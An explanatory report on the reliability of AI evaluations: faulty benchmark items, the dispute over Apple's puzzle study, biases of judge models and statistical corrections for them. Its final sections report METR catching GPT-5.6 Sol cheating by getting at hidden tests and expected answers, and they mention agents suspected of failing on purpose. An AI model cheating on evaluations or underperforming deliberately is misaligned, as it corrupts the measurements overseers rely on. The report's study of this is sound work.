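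For this audit, OpenAI selected the 138 items that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each item, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the items, or about 82. About 49 had tests that required details missing from the description. For example, the task in one item from the Python tool pylint is to add support for type hints, but the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't in the description.

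About 26 more items had tests for features that their descriptions didn't mention. For example, an item from the mathematics library SymPy comes from a code change that fixed three faults. Its description mentions only one, but the tests cover all three. The remaining seven or so items had other problems.

These figures imply a ceiling for an honest solver, meaning one that works only from the description and the program's files. If each of the 82 items rejected every correct answer, a perfect honest solver would score:

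(500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6%

The best reported score at the time was 80.9%, so most of the apparent room for improvement may not have existed. The ceiling is approximate, because some correct repairs will happen to use the required name. If the faulty items accepted a quarter of correct repairs, the expected ceiling would be about 88%. The other 362 items probably don't lower the ceiling much, since o3 solved them consistently. Some could still have tests that pass bad repairs, but auditing the items that a model often fails is a poor way to find such tests.

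OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public items. AI agents investigated the flagged items, and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken (27.4% of the public items). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged item and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public items are broken. The other 445 items did not get this closer review, so the true share could be higher.

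Models can pass some of the items counted as broken in this audit. The best model passed 587 of the same 731 items (80.3%). If 200 items were broken, only 531 were sound, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, it passed at least 105. Some of these were probably false passes, because OpenAI also counted items whose tests check too little of the requested feature. This was the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent-assisted review. Even if the model passed every such item, it must also have passed at least 26 items with other main faults by the review's figures, or 36 by the engineers'. It could have guessed the unstated requirements or seen the solutions in training.

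FrontierMath shows that a mathematical answer key can be as unreliable as a set of software tests. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, but on 11 May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After a human review, Epoch AI released a new version on 12 June that corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42%. In the hardest tier, 19 of the 50 problems were faulty, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* now has 43 problems.

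If all 147 errors had made the grader reject the right answer, someone who solved every problem correctly would have scored 58% on the old version. The actual maximum was probably higher, because a mistake in a problem's wording does not always change its answer.

Experts had vetted both SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath before release. Later auditors could also use stronger models to help find the faults. When a capable model repeatedly gives the same "wrong" answer, there is good reason to check the answer key, though the model may be repeating a mistake.

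### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

A grader can also correctly mark an output as a failure while the evaluator is wrong about why it failed. This was the main issue in a dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025). The paper tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering, on four puzzles of adjustable size. A simulator carried out the model's list of moves and marked the attempt as a failure if any move broke the rules or the puzzle ended in the wrong state.

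The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. Near that point they also began to use fewer tokens for reasoning, although most had plenty left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lack reasoning abilities that generalise beyond a certain complexity.

Most of the argument concerned two puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of N disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never places a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents cross a river in a small boat. An actor may not be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

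*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) makes three main criticisms of Apple's tests. First, they included River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds only three people. These puzzles have no solution, but a model that correctly answered "this is impossible" scored 0. Second, solutions to large Tower of Hanoi puzzles are so long that a model may run out of space or decide to stop, and the grader counted this as a failure. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making its answer too long. Third, several models did very well when Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Lawsen acknowledges that there were too few trials for strong statistical conclusions.

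Readers can check the criticism about length using Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move. The last column below shows how likely a model is to produce a perfect list if it gets each move right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% |
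| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | practically 0 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | practically 0 |

Apple gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the DeepSeek models a limit of 64,000 tokens. The solution for 13 disks would exceed that limit, but the solution for eight, where accuracy was already collapsing, needs only 4% of it. Lawsen's first version assumed that models must write out the full list of moves at every step of their reasoning, which would reach the limit at around seven disks. After commenters objected, Lawsen corrected this and accepted that accuracy collapses well before the limit, but still argued that models choose to stop early.

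The score could also drop suddenly without a sudden drop in ability. Under an all-or-nothing rule, a steady error rate of 1% per move lowers the score from 73% at five disks to 8% at eight (last column). But a steady error rate can't explain all the results, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks and failed before move 50 with twelve.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They defended the rest of their results by looking at where the errors occurred. In the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves. A list that merely stops early contains no wrong move, so this is good evidence against Lawsen's explanation. In River Crossing, the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, although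 the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves. Giving the models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help.

Shojaee and colleagues also reject the test that asks for a program, because they want to know whether a model can carry out the steps itself. This part of the dispute is about what counts as reasoning, so a simulator can't settle it. But Lawsen's test shows that a low score on written-out moves doesn't mean the model lacks the algorithm.

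Later studies support parts of both positions. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) confirmed that River Crossing is unsolvable with more than five pairs and a boat that holds three. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions. The model reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, but struggled with five pairs and a boat that holds three, where far fewer routes lead to a solution. Apple didn't test Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the model's success doesn't show that Apple's grader was wrong about the small puzzles.

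Output length can't fully explain why models fail at the Tower of Hanoi. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time, which mostly removes the need for long outputs, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, let a model make one move at a time and see the result, and this did not delay the collapse.

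Two studies designed their tests to separate the possible causes. *LEAD* (2026) gives the model the best strategy and asks for both the moves and the resulting positions, so a reader can distinguish a badly chosen move from a mistake in tracking the disks. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested frontier models on long chains of logical steps and accounted for unfinished runs separately. Without tools, the models scored 1% on the longest chains even though every request ran to completion, so cut-off answers did not cause the low score. With a tool for running code, the models scored 88%, counting unfinished runs as failures.

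### Whether faulty items change the ranking

People who defend a faulty benchmark sometimes argue that its errors affect every system equally, so the ranking remains valid even if the scores are wrong. Whether this is true depends on how the systems perform on the faulty items. Write f for the share of faulty items, s for a system's pass rate on the sound items and g for its pass rate on the faulty ones:

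score = (1 − f)s + fg

If every system has the same g, the scores rank the systems in the same order as s, and the errors only shrink the gaps. With 82 faulty items in 500, a 10-point lead on the sound items becomes an 8.4-point lead overall. FrontierMath offers some support for this defence. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch AI's announcements, the corrections raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar.

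Models' scores can differ for reasons unrelated to ability. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified items that the company's auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. The 31 items are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had risen in the previous six months. In τ-bench, agents that follow the policy carefully may score lower than agents that don't. On CORE-Bench, a model that rounds its answers would have scored lower than one that prints every decimal.

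These differences matter most near the top of the scale. Suppose Model A solves 405 of the 418 sound items and Model B solves 397. If B's training data included more of the hidden requirements and B passes 20 faulty items to A's five, B wins by 83.4% to 82.0%, although A solved more of the sound items. If A had solved 334 sound items and B 251, B's 15 extra passes on faulty items wouldn't have changed the order. As systems improve, they all approach full marks on the sound items, so the faulty items have more effect on the ranking.

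The defence also doesn't help anyone who relies on the score itself. A company deciding whether to let an agent handle bookings needs to know whether the agent reliably completes 21% of tasks or 40%. OpenAI uses its evaluations in safety decisions, where false fails could make a model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is.

Outsiders can't easily check how much the faults affected the SWE-bench rankings. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that OpenAI published its findings but not its verdict on each item. Ganhotra wants leaderboards to publish a second score on the cleaner items, which would show whether the order changes. The verdicts would also let rivals check OpenAI's work. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* notes that OpenAI may have a strategic interest in retiring a benchmark whose leaked solutions could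 make competing models look better. That isn't evidence that the audit is wrong, and anyone can inspect the pylint and SymPy faults, but those are only two of about 82.

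## Scoring by another AI model

A fixed rule needs something definite to check, such as a number, a set of tests or the final state of a database. Suppose Model M, after repairing the booking fault, also writes the customer a short note about what went wrong. The 14 hidden tests don't examine the note. A programmer could write a rule that looks for "10:00" and "overlap", but a note could contain both and still blame the wrong thing, or explain the fault clearly without using either. People can grade such notes, but they are slow and expensive, so evaluators often use a judge model instead.

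### Comparisons, references and rubrics

In a *pairwise comparison*, the harness sends the judge the customer's request with Model M's note and a rival model's note, labelled A and B, and asks which note is better. The judge answers "A", "B" or "tie". The harness then asks again with the notes swapped. If the judge picks Model M's note both times, Model M wins. If it picks a different note each time, evaluators usually record a tie. Model M's score is its share of wins. This method suits qualities that people find easier to compare than to rate, such as helpfulness or style. The score depends on the rival, though, so Model M could win every comparison if the rival's notes are terrible.

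*Grading against a reference* suits questions that have a right answer but many ways to word it. A person writes the reference, for example "The program counted back-to-back bookings as overlapping." The judge receives the question, the reference and Model M's answer, and decides whether the answer agrees with the reference. If Model M wrote that the code used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than", a text match would fail the answer even though it describes the same fault, but a competent judge would pass it. A judge that follows an incorrect reference will grade answers incorrectly.

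*Grading against a written rubric*, here a list of criteria, suits long answers that can be good in some ways and bad in others. The judge usually sees the conversation with one criterion at a time and answers yes or no, and the harness adds up the points. Say the rubric gives 5 points if the note names the cause, 3 if it explains the repair, and −4 if it mentions a test that the model never ran. A note that names the cause but invents a test gets 1 point out of 8. If the judge misses the invention, the note gets 5. HealthBench, a test of medical chat assistants, has 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*). With other rubrics, the judge gives a rating, such as 1 to 5 for how coherent a summary is.

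### The order and length of answers

Zheng and colleagues, whose 2023 paper made judge models popular, reported that a judge model's verdict could depend on the order of the answers, their length and whether the judge had written one of them. Later experiments have measured these effects more carefully.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested models from four open families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) as judges of answers to 194 prompts. Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders, for 9,312 judgments in all. The judges picked whichever answer came first 77.8% of the time, and swapping the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of cases. Random inconsistency alone can't explain the 55.4% rate. If a judge picks a particular answer with probability p wherever it appears, two independent verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most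 50%.

Other judges favour the second answer instead. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, picked whichever summary came second in both orders for 794 of the 908 pairs where order affected the verdict. It picked whichever came first in both orders for only one pair. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second summary, by 273 pairs to 27. But in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a small test, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. An evaluator therefore can't use the order bias measured in one study to correct a judge's scores in another.

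The order of the answers seems to matter less when one is clearly better. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 AI judges pairs of answers in which people had clearly preferred one, and showed each pair in both orders. The median judge picked the first answer 50.4% of the time.

Asking in both orders and recording a tie when the verdicts conflict removes the effect of a judge's tendency to pick one position, but it also discards information. If a judge slightly prefers Model M's note but nearly always picks the first note it is shown, the evaluator records a tie and doesn't learn of the preference. Scoring with a rubric doesn't entirely avoid position bias. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that some judges favor the first score option in the rubric's list and others favor the last.

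Length is harder to separate from quality, because a longer answer may be a better one. People chose the longer answer in roughly 70% of the comparisons that Bellibatlu and colleagues used, so a judge that does the same may only be matching human preferences. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that judges prefer longer answers even when the extra text is irrelevant or repetitive. It suggests telling the judge to penalise unnecessary length, or cutting all answers to the same length, but cutting could remove the part that makes an answer correct. An evaluator can test a particular judge by padding some answers with repetition and checking whether their scores rise, which would be an error because the padding doesn't improve them.

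### Judges that favour their own family

A judge may prefer its own answer because that answer is better. To rule this out, Pombal and colleagues used criteria that a program can check, such as "no commas" in IFEval, an instruction-following test, and the hidden tests for 177 programming problems in LiveCodeBench. Twelve models wrote answers and judged them. For each judge, the team calculated how often it passed an answer on a criterion the answer had failed. They divided this rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

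On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 6 for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for Qwen 3 235B. On IFEval, most ratios were slightly above 1, and the effect was statistically significant for only two judges.

GPT-5 had a ratio of 20 but was still the most accurate of the twelve judges on LiveCodeBench, with 97% of its verdicts correct. A judge that wrongly passes 0.5% of other models' failures and 10% of its own would have the same ratio while making few mistakes overall. The ratio might also be high because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues tested this by grouping the answers by how hard they were to judge. GPT-5's ratio stayed above 7 in three of the four groups and fell to zero only in the easiest.

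No program can check HealthBench's criteria, so the standard was a majority vote of five judges. GPT-5 scored its own answers about four points out of 100 higher than its general leniency would explain, which could change the order of leading models. The Llama judges showed no strong preference for their own answers. After controlling for quality, *Play Favorites* (2025) found that Llama 3 8B even marked its own answers down.

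Judges can also favour other models from their family. Measuring this effect requires comparing judges, and Awuni and colleagues show how easily an analyst can misjudge its size from one judge's scores alone. Their Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available wins, far more than it gave other families. But Qwen wrote the best answers, and the other three judges also preferred them, giving them 54.4%, so the Qwen judge added 7.6 points. The Yi judge gave Yi's weaker answers only 49.7%, which looks unbiased, but the other judges gave them 42.1%, so it also added 7.6 points. The average across the four families was 6.7 points.

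Judges may prefer their own family's text partly because it is familiar. On average, a judge found each token of its own family's text about twice as predictable as a token of other families' text, and controlling for predictability reduced the measured preference by 61%. That would also explain why hiding the names of the models being judged does little. When *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) revealed the names to judges of medical answers, self-preference fell slightly. Using several judges from different families helps more. In Pombal and colleagues' test, a majority vote of five judges reduced self-preference on IFEval but did not eliminate it.

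### Rewording the instructions

Bellibatlu and colleagues also tested whether a judge's verdict depends on how the evaluator words the question. One pair of wordings was "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They sent each of 880 items to a judge four times, twice with each wording. They measured the effect of rewording as how much more often the verdicts differed between the two wordings than between repeats of the same wording.

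| What the judge decides | Possible answers | Agreement lost through rewording |
|---|---|---|
| How coherent a summary is | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Whether a statement is accurate | Yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Which of two answers is better | A or B | 4.5 points |
| Which of two passages is more relevant | A or B | 3.4 points |

The evidence is strongest for coherence and accuracy. For the two A-or-B tasks, after allowing for the similarity of models from one company, the team couldn't establish that the loss exceeds two points, the smallest loss they considered important in practice. Much of the loss on coherence comes from the five-point scale. When they counted 4 and 5 as "high" and the rest as "low", the loss fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points. An evaluator who needs only a pass or a fail should therefore ask the judge for that. The method of calling the judge also affects its consistency.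 Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same coherence rating to an identical prompt 99.8% of the time when the team called it directly, but 68.4% of the time when an agent harness sent it the items in batches of 50.

These figures concern changes that shouldn't affect the verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) instead reversed the meaning of the criterion for 1,000 HealthBench conversations without changing the answers. The verdict flipped for only 16.8% of the answers from Gemma and 32.2% of those from Llama. Some of the unchanged verdicts may be correct, because an answer that never mentions emergency care fails both "advises emergency care" and "advises against emergency care". But an evaluator shouldn't assume that a judge applies a criterion just because it is in the prompt. An evaluator can test this with little effort by reversing some criteria by hand, in cases where the verdict has to change.

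### When a new version replaces the judge

A provider may replace the judge model between two evaluations. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested the common assumption that newer judges are stricter. They gave the same prompt and the same 348 machine-learning research proposals to consecutive versions of a judge from each of three model families.

Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on a specially built test set, but on the wider pool of proposals the difference could have been due to chance. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals in its pool the same score. It still wrote a specific justification for each one, so an evaluator who read only the justifications wouldn't have noticed. If a funder had used the scores to choose the top 30%, changing the model version would have replaced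 59% of the winners.

The remedy depends on what changed. If the new judge is uniformly more lenient, evaluators can adjust the scores. If it ranks the proposals differently, they have to rescore everything, because no adjustment of the old scores can recover the new order. If it can no longer tell good proposals from bad ones, they shouldn't use it. Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 test calls are enough to tell which of these has happened.

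In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) found similar shifts in the marking of student essays. The study used 12 judges, 977 Portuguese essays and 1,400 English ones. All five version changes shifted the scores, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. A school that switched judges between two year groups could mistake such a shift for a change in the students' writing. Rescoring the same 20 essays with both versions revealed four of the five shifts. This check requires access to the old version, or at least to the scores it gave the same essays. One provider closed off access to a judge partway through the study.

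### Why 95% agreement can mean nothing

Evaluators often defend a judge by reporting its rate of agreement with people. Suppose Model M writes 10,000 notes, and people would call 500 of them misleading. A judge that never flags anything would agree with people on the other 9,500 notes, a rate of 95%, but would miss all 500 misleading ones.

*Cohen's kappa* compares the agreement with the amount that would arise by chance if the two raters kept their overall rates but labelled the notes independently:

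kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

People pass 95% of the notes and this judge passes 100%, so chance agreement is 0.95 × 1.00 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95. Kappa is (0.95 − 0.95) / (1 − 0.95) = 0.

Another judge flags 95% of the misleading notes (its *sensitivity*, or recall) and leaves 90% of the good ones unflagged (its *specificity*). It flags 475 misleading notes and 950 good ones. It agrees with people on only 90.25% of the notes, less than the judge that flags nothing, but its kappa is about 0.45.

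Kappa also depends on how common the misleading notes are. If half the notes were misleading, the same judge would have a kappa of 0.85 without being any better. Kappas from two benchmarks therefore aren't directly comparable, and evaluators should report sensitivity and specificity as well.

Correlation, another common measure, can't show whether a judge is too strict. Sunkavalli's 12 judges all had correlations with human scores between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the strictest and the most lenient differed by 219 points out of 1,000. Such a difference in strictness wouldn't matter to someone who only wants a ranking from one judge, but it could decide who passes an exam.

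### Correcting a score for known errors

The judge in the example flags 1,425 of the 10,000 notes, of which 475 are misleading and 950, or two-thirds, are fine. An evaluator who published the judge's raw output would report that 14.25% of the notes are misleading, almost three times the true rate.

If the evaluator knows the judge's error rates, simple algebra removes the bias. The judge's flags come from misleading notes that it catches and good notes that it flags by mistake:

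observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

observed = (1 − specificity) + true × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The evaluator then solves for the true rate:

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.1425 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.0425 / 0.85 = 0.05

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) takes this formula from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. The same arithmetic applies to medical screening, where a test for a rare disease can produce more false alarms than correct detections.

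The raw figure also understates progress. If the developer halved the true rate from 5% to 2.5%, the judge's figure would fall only from 14.25% to about 12.1%. Once the true rate exceeds two-thirds, the bias reverses and this judge reports too few misleading notes. If sensitivity and specificity add up to exactly 1, the judge is equally likely to flag good and misleading notes, so its flags contain no information about the true rate and the formula divides by zero.

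### What 200 human labels can do

Nobody knows a judge's error rates in advance, so the evaluator has to estimate them. People label a sample of notes without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the evaluator counts how many of the misleading notes the judge caught and how many of the good ones it passed. These estimates are uncertain, and a small error in them can change the corrected rate considerably. If the true specificity were 92% instead of 90%, the corrected rate would be 7.2% instead of 5%, and if it were 88%, the corrected rate would be 2.7%.

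Lee and colleagues combine the sources of error in one formula. Here n is the number of notes the judge graded, m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of misleading and good notes in the human sample, p is the observed rate, t the corrected rate, and s₁ and s₀ the estimated sensitivity and specificity:

standard error = √( p(1 − p)/n + t²s₁(1 − s₁)/m₁ + (1 − t)²s₀(1 − s₀)/m₀ ) / (s₁ + s₀ − 1)

A random sample of 200 notes would contain about 10 misleading notes and 190 good ones. With 10,000 notes graded by the judge, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, nearly all of it from uncertainty about specificity, so grading a million notes would barely reduce it. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the mix of labels deliberately, and in this case most of the labels should go to good notes.

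The evaluator could also ignore the judge and report that people found 10 misleading notes in 200. The standard error of that estimate is only 1.5 percentage points, so using the judge has made the answer less precise.

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same labels differently. It starts with the judge's average over all the notes and adds the average difference between people and the judge on the labelled sample:

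estimate = judge's rate on all notes + (human rate − judge's rate) on the sample

Suppose people flag 10 notes in the sample (5%) and the judge flags 28 (14%). The estimate is 14.25% + (5% − 14%) = 5.25%. An analyst can reduce the influence of a noisy judge by multiplying both of the judge's percentages by a weight below 1. In this example the best weight is about one third.

| Use of the same 200 human labels | Standard error |
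|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.5 points |
| Correction for error rates | 2.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, judge weighted by one third | 1.3 points |

The judge does little to reduce the standard error here because it flags so many good notes. If its specificity were 99%, ordinary prediction-powered inference would have a standard error of about 0.8 points, half that from the human labels alone.

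Lee and colleagues calculate when their correction beats human labelling, assuming the judge can grade an unlimited number of outputs. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%. At 90%, the correction helps only if the true rate is between about 17% and 83%, so it is least useful for rare faults, which safety evaluators are often looking for. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of answers, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier test.

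The two methods also fail in different circumstances. Suppose the 200 labels come from an older batch in which 25% of the notes were misleading. Prediction-powered inference would then give 8% on average instead of 5%, because it relies on the sample resembling the notes the judge is grading. The error-rate correction would still give 5%, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity hadn't changed.

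Self-preference can break that condition. Suppose the judge catches 95% of a rival's misleading notes but only 60% of those from its own family. If both models mislead customers 5% of the time and the evaluator corrects both scores with the rival's error rates, the model from the judge's family will appear to mislead customers only 2.9% of the time. Labelling a separate sample for each model prevents this, but the human work grows with the number of models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that small samples make the corrected figures unstable, and that checking for differences between models can reveal an unreliable comparison but not fix it.

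### Measurement, opinion and experts who disagree

In metrology terms, a judge's "fail" is an indication, like the position of a pointer. With a sample labelled by humans, an evaluator can turn many such indications into a measurement result, which gives the share of notes that the labellers would call misleading and the uncertainty of that figure. The result depends on the judge's exact version and instructions, so the log should contain both. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats a judge with a restructured prompt as a new measuring instrument that needs its own tests.

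Without such a sample, the verdict is closer to a weakly supported opinion. A judge's written justification doesn't provide the documented basis that an accredited laboratory needs. Mistral-Small 3.2, for example, wrote different justifications for identical scores. Sunkavalli found that asking one judge the same question several times and averaging the scores makes the result more stable but not more accurate, because the average keeps the judge's bias. The same doubts apply to Anthropic's index of AI-led research, which the company's own models rated.

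The correction formula assumes that each note is either misleading or not, and Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have a procedure for settling disagreements. But experts often disagree. In Awuni and colleagues' study, two researchers labelled the same 400 pairs of answers and agreed on 266 (kappa 0.48). The team had already excluded a third annotator under quality criteria it had set in advance.

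Some disagreement comes only from vague instructions or careless work, and training can reduce it. The two trained human raters who scored Sunkavalli's English essays differed in average strictness by about 1% of the scale, whereas the AI judges were spread over 15% to 33% of it. But two competent doctors can read the same rubric carefully and still disagree about whether an answer should have advised the patient to go to hospital.

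In such cases there is no single true rate to recover. Suppose one expert considers 5% of Model M's notes misleading and another considers 12% misleading. If the evaluator corrects the judge's 14.25%, the result is about 5% with the first expert's labels and about 12% with the second's. Grading more notes won't remove this difference. The evaluator could report both figures, or report the average share of experts who object to a note, which is 8.5%. A company that wants to avoid any serious complaint might instead count every note to which at least one expert objects. These figures measure different things, so the evaluator has to choose what to measure before the labelling starts.

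Evaluators sometimes keep only the items on which the experts agree. This gives them clean labels, but the items they keep are probably easier, so the judge's error rates will look lower than they are on the full set. An evaluator who does this should at least report how many items the experts disputed. In Awuni and colleagues' sample, the experts disputed a third of the items.

### Whether the checking ever ends

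Like the judges that read logs, a judge model used to check another judge needs checking too. Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite Kohli's estimate that nine leading judges from seven families provide only about two independent votes. Pombal and colleagues faced the same difficulty on HealthBench. Their five-judge standard included members of all the model families under test, so they expect it to understate self-preference.

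But evaluators can run many checks on the judge without getting another verdict. Software can swap the order of the answers, repeat a prompt or compare the judge's results with criteria that a program can verify. An evaluator can also insert an error into a good note and see whether the judge finds it. A judge that fails these tests is unreliable, whatever anyone thinks of the individual notes. The evaluator still needs people to check the judge's view of what makes a note misleading, because it could pass the tests and still be wrong about that.

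Human judgement is imperfect too, but it is part of what the evaluator is trying to measure when the claim is about what customers or doctors would accept. Someone has to decide which people set the standard and how they settle disagreements, and readers can dispute that decision if the evaluator publishes it. People only need to label enough answers to estimate the AI judge's error rates, rather than recheck every verdict. A new version of the judge, a new prompt or a new kind of model to grade can change those rates, and the evaluator then needs fresh evidence that the old correction still applies.

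## Runs that need a ruling before they can be scored

Sometimes a grader works as specified, but the evaluator still doesn't know how to count the run. Suppose Model M passes all 14 tests on the booking task because it copied the repair from the program's version history. The tests ran properly and the program now works, so there is no grading error to correct, but someone still has to make a ruling, which is a decision about whether the run counts as a success.

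An evaluator can fix a grading error by repairing the answer key or the tests and grading the output again. Regrading can't settle a run that needs a ruling, because the ruling depends on what the evaluation is supposed to measure. Evaluators need rulings when an agent refuses a task, the computer crashes, a run hits a limit, or they suspect an agent of failing on purpose. These cases can overlap with grading errors, because some agents pass by exploiting a weak test, and a better test would have caught the exploit. Since a ruling is the evaluator's conclusion, the log should keep the grader's original verdict beside it.

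### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model it had tested before release, was either 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on a ruling (METR, 2026). The result was a *50% time horizon*, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task at which it predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs. METR estimates the horizon from an agent's results on more than a hundred software tasks.

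METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same type of agent harness. It counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task disallows. In one task the model obtained information about hidden tests, and in another it got at hidden code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon under three rulings:

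| Ruling on cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, is so high because leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model. Each interval also assumes that its ruling is right. The 11.3-hour estimate, which counts the attempts as failures, and the 71-hour estimate, which leaves them out, each fall outside the other's interval.

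A simplified example shows why the horizon moves so far. METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and the horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. Suppose the odds of success halve whenever the length of the task doubles. If an agent passes 40% of its 16-hour tasks, its odds are 2 to 3, and its horizon is 16 × 2/3 ≈ 10.7 hours. If a different ruling raises the pass rate on those tasks to 80%, the odds become 4 to 1 and the horizon becomes 64 hours, which is six times as long.

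METR still reached a conclusion about risk from other evidence, namely benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and therefore didn't believe that the model could fully automate AI research. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR writes that the review didn't change any of its conclusions. The difficulty has continued. In November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and the rest of the title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

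### The same choice with a hundred runs

The arithmetic is easier to see with a plain pass rate. Suppose an agent completes 100 runs, with 50 clean passes, 20 passes by cheating and 30 failures.

| Ruling on the 20 cheating runs | Score | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 50/100 = 50% | How often does the agent do the task within the rules? |
| Left out | 50/80 = 62.5% | How often does it succeed in the runs where it doesn't cheat? |
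| Success | 70/100 = 70% | How often does it satisfy the grader by any means? |

None of these answers a fourth question, which is how often the agent would pass if it couldn't cheat. Write q for the share of the 20 runs that it would then have passed:

pass rate without cheating = (50 + 20q) / 100

Counting the runs as failures is equivalent to setting q = 0, counting them as successes to setting q = 1, and leaving them out to setting q = 0.625, the pass rate in the other 80 runs. The last value is probably too high if the agent cheats mostly on tasks it finds hard. The range from 50% to 70% assumes that the evaluator has caught every cheating run. If five of the 50 "clean" passes involved undetected cheating, the lower end would be 45%.

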